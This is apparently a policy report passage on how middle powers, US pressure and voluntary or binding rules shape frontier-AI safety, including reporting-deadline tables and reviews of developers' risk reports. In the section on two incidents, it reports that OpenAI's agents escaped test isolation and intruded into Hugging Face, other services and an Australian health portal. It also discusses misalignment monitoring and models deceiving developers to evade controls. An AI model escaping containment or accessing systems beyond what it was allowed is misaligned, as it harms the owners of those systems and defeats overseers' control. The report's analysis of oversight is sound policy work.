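Brookings expects the United States to react even to a carefully presented coalition. Washington could attach conditions to licences for advanced chips, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, use security relationships to discourage members, or turn to the trade powers it uses for semiconductors. Middle powers are exposed to this kind of pressure. For example, the computing cluster for Noetra, Japan's main industrial AI project, is to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so American officials will have some control over a project meant to make Japan more independent.

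Threats over digital rules have worked at least once, when Canada gave up its tax on digital services to help its trade talks. They did not stop the EU from fining Google under its competition rules or keeping its obligations for frontier developers. However, the EU has yet to impose anything expensive on a developer under the AI Act, so nobody knows how it would respond to a serious threat over frontier AI.

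The United States may also put pressure on countries over which groups they join. Brookings describes a draft letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026, from the State Department to 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI. According to the draft, membership of Pax Silica is incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The likely target is China's World AI Cooperation Organisation, which launched in July with 29 members. But the draft does not name China, and its wording could also cover a testing board led by Canada. Reuters could not establish whether the State Department would send the letter.

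The strongest pressure concerns access to the models themselves. According to Winter-Levy, when the US government cut off access to Mythos and Fable in June 2026, it also temporarily barred OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to the public. GovAI suggests that American national security concerns may now be a bigger barrier to European access than European regulation.

That weakens the usual warning that strict rules will drive American models away, because a country with no rules could still lose the models suddenly. But it also gives governments a reason not to annoy Washington.

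### Leicht's case against seeking leverage

Leicht thinks middle powers should largely stop trying to influence how American companies develop frontier models. Leicht expects a developer to obey a foreign rule only while the burden is small. If it became serious, the company could ask the US administration for help, and Europe would have to give way or risk retaliation. Leicht accepts that the safety chapter of the EU's Code is an effective tool but is unsure how much it adds to California's SB 53.

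Foreign regulation also works best when few people notice it. Mid-level officials can agree on the details, companies build compliance departments, and by the time politicians object, the rules are hard to remove. Leicht thinks this may explain the success of the EU's data protection law. The same approach can't work for frontier AI now that presidents pay attention to the technology, and Leicht doubts that even a Democratic administration would welcome European regulation of American companies.

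Leicht adds that trying to influence American developers does harm. American opponents can dismiss safety rules as "European-style", and a middle power that devotes its influence to testing has less left to secure chips and models. Leicht would rather governments manage deployment by preparing hospitals and banks for AI-assisted attacks, investing in defensive technology and making sure their own economies benefit. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, similarly argue that the race in which middle powers can compete and even lead is adapting frontier AI to their own governments and economies.

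Leicht's strongest argument is the one about enforcement. The AI Office's formal requests and its inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic don't refute it, because none has yet had serious consequences for a developer. The argument about American politics has weakened, because Californian lawmakers, members of Congress and six large companies have moved towards duties that Leicht's opponents wanted. That makes it harder for Americans to dismiss outside testing as a foreign idea.

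Managing deployment also has limits. A hospital can patch its software faster, but it can't stop a developer's agent from escaping during a test. A government that gives up on influencing development has to prepare for whatever comes out of a laboratory, with only as much warning as the developer chooses to give.

Newman (2026) is sceptical for another reason, arguing in *The table Carney wants a seat at?* that private companies have already taken much of the power that middle powers hope to share. Nvidia's market value, for example, is between the yearly output of Japan and that of Germany. This argument exaggerates the companies' position, because market value is not comparable to yearly output, and in June a single government directive was enough to take Anthropic's best models offline.

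### The case for pooling

Brookings and Chatham House accept that no middle power can match the United States or China, but think a group of them could bargain for better terms. Brookings wants Europe, Japan and South Korea to share expensive resources such as computing power, testing and large training runs, while each country keeps control over how it uses them. Members would get access in proportion to what they contribute, buy from one another, and keep openly available models in case an American supplier cut them off.

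Chatham House offers middle powers four options: specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, share capacity with other countries, or hedge by using several suppliers. Its best argument for sharing is that a country in a group is harder to isolate or coerce. It says sharing works best when countries face the same threats, trust one another and can enforce discipline. Europe often fails to enforce discipline. Brookings complains that member states still compete over who will host the computers and whose national champion will lead.

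Money is the other obstacle. Brookings estimates that a credible effort in industrial AI would cost several hundred billion dollars, while European programmes can plausibly provide tens of billions. Leicht estimates that a competitive frontier model would cost about $500 billion over four years and require some three million advanced chips, most likely from Nvidia. Leicht thinks allied democracies could afford this but probably won't pay for it.

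The two sides agree on more than their headlines suggest. Leicht also wants middle powers to keep their strengths in the supply chain, and suggests that they build data centres for American companies in return for equal commercial access to models. If Washington then restricted exports, companies with billions invested abroad would lobby against the restrictions. Forethought similarly proposes helping the United States compete with China in exchange for continued access, but concedes that it is hard to say what Britain could do if Washington broke the deal.

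These are mostly plans for securing access or building alternatives. Brookings does not claim that its coalition would change how OpenAI tests its models. The coalition might do so indirectly, because a government with another supplier is freer to enforce a rule that its first supplier dislikes.

### Carnegie's four scenarios

Middle powers' leverage may depend on how the technology develops. Winter-Levy sorts possible futures by how fast frontier AI improves and by the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives.

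| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Slower progress | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| Fast progress | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

Chokepoint World is the scenario with fast progress and a large gap; this report infers where the other three fit from their names. In Chokepoint World, huge amounts of computing power produce dramatic gains, companies stop rivals from copying their models, and American export controls keep China short of chips. The United States then has the motive and the means to restrict the best systems, perhaps giving access to allied governments but not the public. A middle power's best option may be to hold a place in the supply chain that makes Washington reluctant to cut it off. Winter-Levy thinks such positions are valuable in almost every scenario.

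If the leading American models were only slightly better than the alternatives, a European regulator could bargain harder with an American developer, because European hospitals and companies could switch. But controlling that developer would then do less for safety, since the alternatives would have nearly the same dangerous abilities and some would be free to download. If the gap were large, influence over two or three companies would matter a great deal, but middle powers would be least able to get it. This is a serious problem for a strategy that relies on market access alone.

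### What would settle it

The evidence so far comes from rules that were cheap to follow or had little to do with frontier safety. A real test would require the Commission, or several governments together, to order an American developer to do something expensive that no American law or agreement already required. A good example would be an order to retrain a model because its safeguards were too weak, since a company could not easily do that for Europe alone. The AI Office's inquiries could lead to such an order in 2027.

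If the developer then sold the retrained model in the United States too, and the order survived American threats, Leicht would be wrong about the limits of foreign influence. If the company changed only its European service or withdrew from Europe, European law would have affected deployment but not development. If the Commission dropped the order to avoid tariffs, Leicht would be right about enforcement, and the next question would be whether the order would have survived if the EU, Japan, Britain and Canada had issued it together.

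## Whether voluntary commitments are enough

Outside the EU and a few American states, governments still depend mainly on voluntary promises from frontier developers. The Trump administration thinks promises can work because companies care about their reputations and don't want to annoy the White House. Companies can also make a promise in weeks, while a law may take years. Governments that want mandatory testing expect companies to keep only the promises that are easy to keep. Researchers have been checking how well companies keep their promises since the first major set in 2023.

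### The 2023 promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to President Biden's White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined a year later. They promised, among other things, to have outsiders look for dangerous abilities in their models, to share information about risks with governments and one another, and to protect unreleased model weights from theft.

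Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked all 16 companies. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats, and looked for answers in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 answers. They agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

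The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. This is somewhat reassuring because the six include most of the developers that governments worry about.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give two averages for this commitment, 17% and 22.9%, but only the lower one fits their other results. None of the remaining five met all three requirements, so the average can't be higher than about 21%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government.

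These scores measure what companies disclose, which may differ from what they do. A company that guards its model weights well but doesn't say so, perhaps for good security reasons, scores zero. The scoring was generous in other places, where companies that make no audio or images could get full marks for watermarking them. Every question also counts equally, so the seven on public reporting affect the total more than the three on securing model weights.

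A bigger problem is that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group. Anthropic might have tested its models just as much without promising the White House anything. A good score also doesn't rule out accidents. OpenAI had the best score, and its agents caused both incidents described below. None of the 30 questions covered whether a developer can contain a model during a test.

### The Seoul frameworks

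Eight of the twenty Seoul signatories had still not published a safety framework in December 2025, ten months after the deadline, although publishing one is the easiest of their promises to check.

The frameworks that did exist were often weak. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where accidents can kill people. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best of the twelve on each criterion would have reached only 52%. Almost none of the companies said what level of ability would make them pause development, although they had promised in Seoul to stop if they could not reduce a severe risk.

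The researchers work for SaferAI, which campaigns for enforcement, and their criteria are more demanding than the Seoul text. A score of 20% therefore means poor risk management by the standards of other industries, not that a company broke 80% of its promises. The researchers also scored documents, so a careful company with a vague framework would score badly.

Companies can rewrite their frameworks too. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a public argument between Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Nathan Calvin, who campaigns on AI safety. Calvin complained that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy had dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. He also objected to a second, weaker framework, which Anthropic wrote to comply with California's SB 53. That framework contains nothing binding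 about models that only Anthropic's staff use.

Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. He also listed sacrifices that Anthropic had made for safety, such as delaying its Mythos model, blocking many biology questions and supporting SB 53 when regulation was unpopular. These sacrifices were real, but the commitment that Anthropic dropped could have required the biggest sacrifice, as supporters of mandatory rules would predict.

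The second framework is better evidence for the American side. Once a law makes a company's own document enforceable, the company has a reason to put less in it. A government that wants strong duties therefore has to write them into the law itself, which is slower and makes errors in the details more likely.

### Two incidents involving OpenAI's agents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and had tried to isolate them from the internet. OpenAI later reported that the models escaped this isolation and broke into its own research systems and those of Hugging Face. It attributed most of the activity to a research model that only its staff could use, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol.

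Agents had already begun communicating with one another in unexpected ways in May, and had caused an outage inside OpenAI in early July. The company also concluded that the safeguards it runs on its commercial products would have identified the attack as unsafe. So it was monitoring its customers' use of its models more closely than its own tests.

The attack on Hugging Face began on 9 July. By 22 July OpenAI had admitted in a blog post that its models were responsible, according to *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026). About a week later it disclosed that the agents had also accessed four other online services, as *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported.

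The Australian incident happened first but became known much later. In June an OpenAI agent got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service portal, a government website with data from Australia's public health insurance scheme. iTnews' *Australian Medicare data portal "infiltrated" by OpenAI agent* reported that the agent reached public and non-public files. OpenAI said these contained aggregate data and file names, and that its review had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records (Compton (2026), in *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website*).

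OpenAI told the Australian government about the June breach on 10 September, 72 to 101 days after it happened, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 23 September, 13 days after his government was told, and complained that the company had taken too long, as ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reported.

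### Whom a developer would have to tell

OpenAI signed the White House Accord and the Paris Call only after these incidents. The table shows what would happen if similar incidents occurred now, under those two texts, EU law and California law.

| Rule | Who hears about it | Deadline | An incident like Hugging Face | An incident like the Australian one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | The AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Covered, unless the exemption for testing applies | Doubtful, because the harm was small |
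| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Covered only if the model deceived its developer | Probably not covered |
| White House Accord | The company's internal team, outside auditor and board committee | None | Covered, but the news could stay among them | The same |
| Paris Call | Other signatories, in a way they have yet to settle | None | Covered in principle | Covered in principle, though Australia has not signed |

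The shortest deadline that might apply is the EU's five-day limit. It starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, so OpenAI's blog post, published at most 13 days after the attack began, could have come within the limit or after it. The testing exemption is a harder problem for the AI Office, especially with the research model, which OpenAI had not released.

California's law covers less than its title suggests. Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute whether an agent that escapes from a hacking test has deceived anyone. An agent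 reading some file names on a foreign website would almost certainly not count as a critical safety incident.

None of the four clearly requires the developer to tell the victim. The AI Office might know about an intrusion in Canberra within five days while the Australian government still hasn't been told. Governments could fill this gap simply by requiring a developer to notify the owner of any outside system its model enters without permission, however small the harm.

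A reporting deadline also has no effect until the developer notices the problem. OpenAI said it told Australian officials after it discovered the activity. If it discovered the activity on 6 September, it reported it within four days, which would satisfy even the EU's Code. The failure would then be that nobody noticed for two months or more, and only a duty to monitor agents during tests would have helped. If OpenAI knew in July, Australia could have learned of the activity several weeks earlier under a legal deadline.

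The Paris Call is weaker than either law in most ways, but it is the only one of the four that explicitly covers signs of trouble before any harm occurs. The odd behaviour in May would have been such a sign. A company that interprets the promise generously might warn others earlier than the law requires, but companies face no penalty for breaking it.

### What binding rules cost

Much of the best evidence on the cost of regulation comes from the GDPR, the EU data protection law that took effect in May 2018 and that Vance criticised in Paris.

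*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compares young technology companies in the EU and the United States before and after the regulation took effect. Afterward, the European companies had fewer funding rounds than the American trend would predict, and raised less money in each. The study covers only the first months, when investors were still guessing how regulators would behave.

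The effect on new products looks larger. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019 and found that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the launch of new ones. Most apps have few users, but it is hard to know in advance which will become popular, so some of the missing ones would probably have been good. The paper estimated that, in the long run, users would lose about a third of the value they got from apps. It did not put a value on the extra privacy.

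*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) gives some support to Vance's argument that rules protect incumbents. The researchers tracked which outside technology suppliers more than 27,000 websites used. A week after the GDPR took effect, the sites were using 15% fewer suppliers for European visitors. Because they mostly dropped small suppliers, concentration in the supplier market rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained share. Most of these effects had faded by the end of 2018, though not in advertising.

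These studies are careful, but their findings apply poorly to frontier developers. The GDPR applies to almost anyone who handles personal data, including a single programmer with a free app, while the EU's systemic-risk duties apply to a handful of companies that can afford to train enormous models. If meeting those duties cost €20 million a year (an invented figure), a developer with a budget of €10 billion would spend 0.2% of it on compliance, while one with a budget of €200 million would spend 10%. The smaller developer might decide to stay below the compute threshold, so the risk to competition is real for the few companies trying to catch up.

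GovAI's data on delayed releases are more applicable here because they cover the relevant companies. They show that European data protection law has delayed American models, but there is no strong evidence so far that the AI Act has. A month's delay to a leading model could easily cost a frontier developer more than its entire compliance staff, and the Act's first year of real enforcement will show whether it causes such delays.

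The best-known estimate of the cost of the AI Act itself is out of date. Mueller (2021) put the cost at €31 billion over five years and predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20%, in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank sceptical of tech regulation. He relied on figures from CEPS, a Brussels think tank that had worked for the European Commission. Three CEPS researchers, Laurer, Renda and Yeung (2021), objected in *Clarifying the Costs for the EU's AI Act* that he had misread their 17% overhead figure, which applied only to high-risk systems and only to companies that did none of the required work already. Whoever was right, both sides were arguing about a draft with no rules for general-purpose models, so neither estimate covers the frontier duties.

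### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The American approach depends on outsiders checking companies with the companies' consent. The best example so far is METR's work on Anthropic's risk reports.

In August 2026, Anthropic published its second risk report, a 186-page document that raised the company's rating for the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026)). The company also admitted to a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. Outsiders could not easily have found that gap, and might not have learned of it without the voluntary report.

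METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) came out on 20 October. The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had removed from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

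That criticism is useful, and a company that only wanted good publicity would not have invited it. Still, the terms strongly favoured Anthropic, which could veto the whole review or delete any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions at its request. However, they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight".

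Five days before that review appeared, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its results. This went beyond the Accord, which calls for an outside auditor or evaluator but doesn't specify what they may see.

The first results, on 5 November, show that this access came with limits on what METR could publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that redactions had happened. The public therefore got mostly METR's conclusions, whereas it had got the full reasoning when METR had seen little evidence.

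The difference between the public and private versions of a company's risk report matters most when the company is close to a threshold. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed that threshold. Anthropic also estimated how much AI was speeding up its research, and its public report put the gain at less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company conceded in the private version that it might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. A regulator who read only the public version would have been too confident that the gain was below two.

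Voluntary review can still change what a company writes. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covered the February edition, METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. By May Anthropic had prepared changes, and METR (2026) expected them to appear in the public report. However, METR can't order a company to delay a model or even to accept a review. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), but xAI, which signed the Accord, did not.

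Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not yet make standardised claims about loss of control that an outsider could verify or disprove, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. This is a problem for binding rules as well as voluntary commitments, because an auditor with a legal right to inspect a company would face the same difficulty. Cotra wants companies to publish much more of their evidence first, so that other researchers can work out what good standards would be. This is a reason for governments to require disclosure before they require companies to meet a safety standard.

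### What the evidence supports

Voluntary commitments seem to affect some companies. Anthropic gave METR access, and after the summer's incidents both Anthropic and OpenAI reported slowing some training to improve safety. No law required either step. The record is much worse for companies outside the leading group, for promises that are expensive to keep, and for anything outsiders can't see. Australia's government was not told for at least ten weeks that someone else's software had been inside its website. Promises alone are therefore not enough, at least for incident reporting.

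The binding rules that already exist might not have required OpenAI to report either incident, so the case for mandatory rules also has a weakness. Governments need better definitions as much as they need more laws. The claim that mandatory rules would badly hurt frontier innovation is unproven, because the evidence for it comes mostly from small firms under a different law.

A study of reporting times would settle part of the argument. Researchers would record three dates for every serious incident at the large developers from 2025 to 2028: when it happened, when the developer noticed, and when it told an authority or the victim. They would compare incidents covered by the EU's reporting duty with exempt ones, such as those during early tests. If the delay between noticing and telling fell after August 2026 only for the covered incidents, the law would probably be the reason. If it fell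 equally for both groups, the Accord or the bad publicity of that summer would be a better explanation.

The researchers would need access to the companies' internal records, since otherwise they would count only the incidents that companies chose to disclose. The AI Office could demand some of those records, and METR has already seen some of Anthropic's. Even with those records, the study could not show whether mandatory testing prevents harm. To find that out, someone would have to record how often a test leads a developer to delay or change a model, and whether this happens more often when a regulator will read the result.
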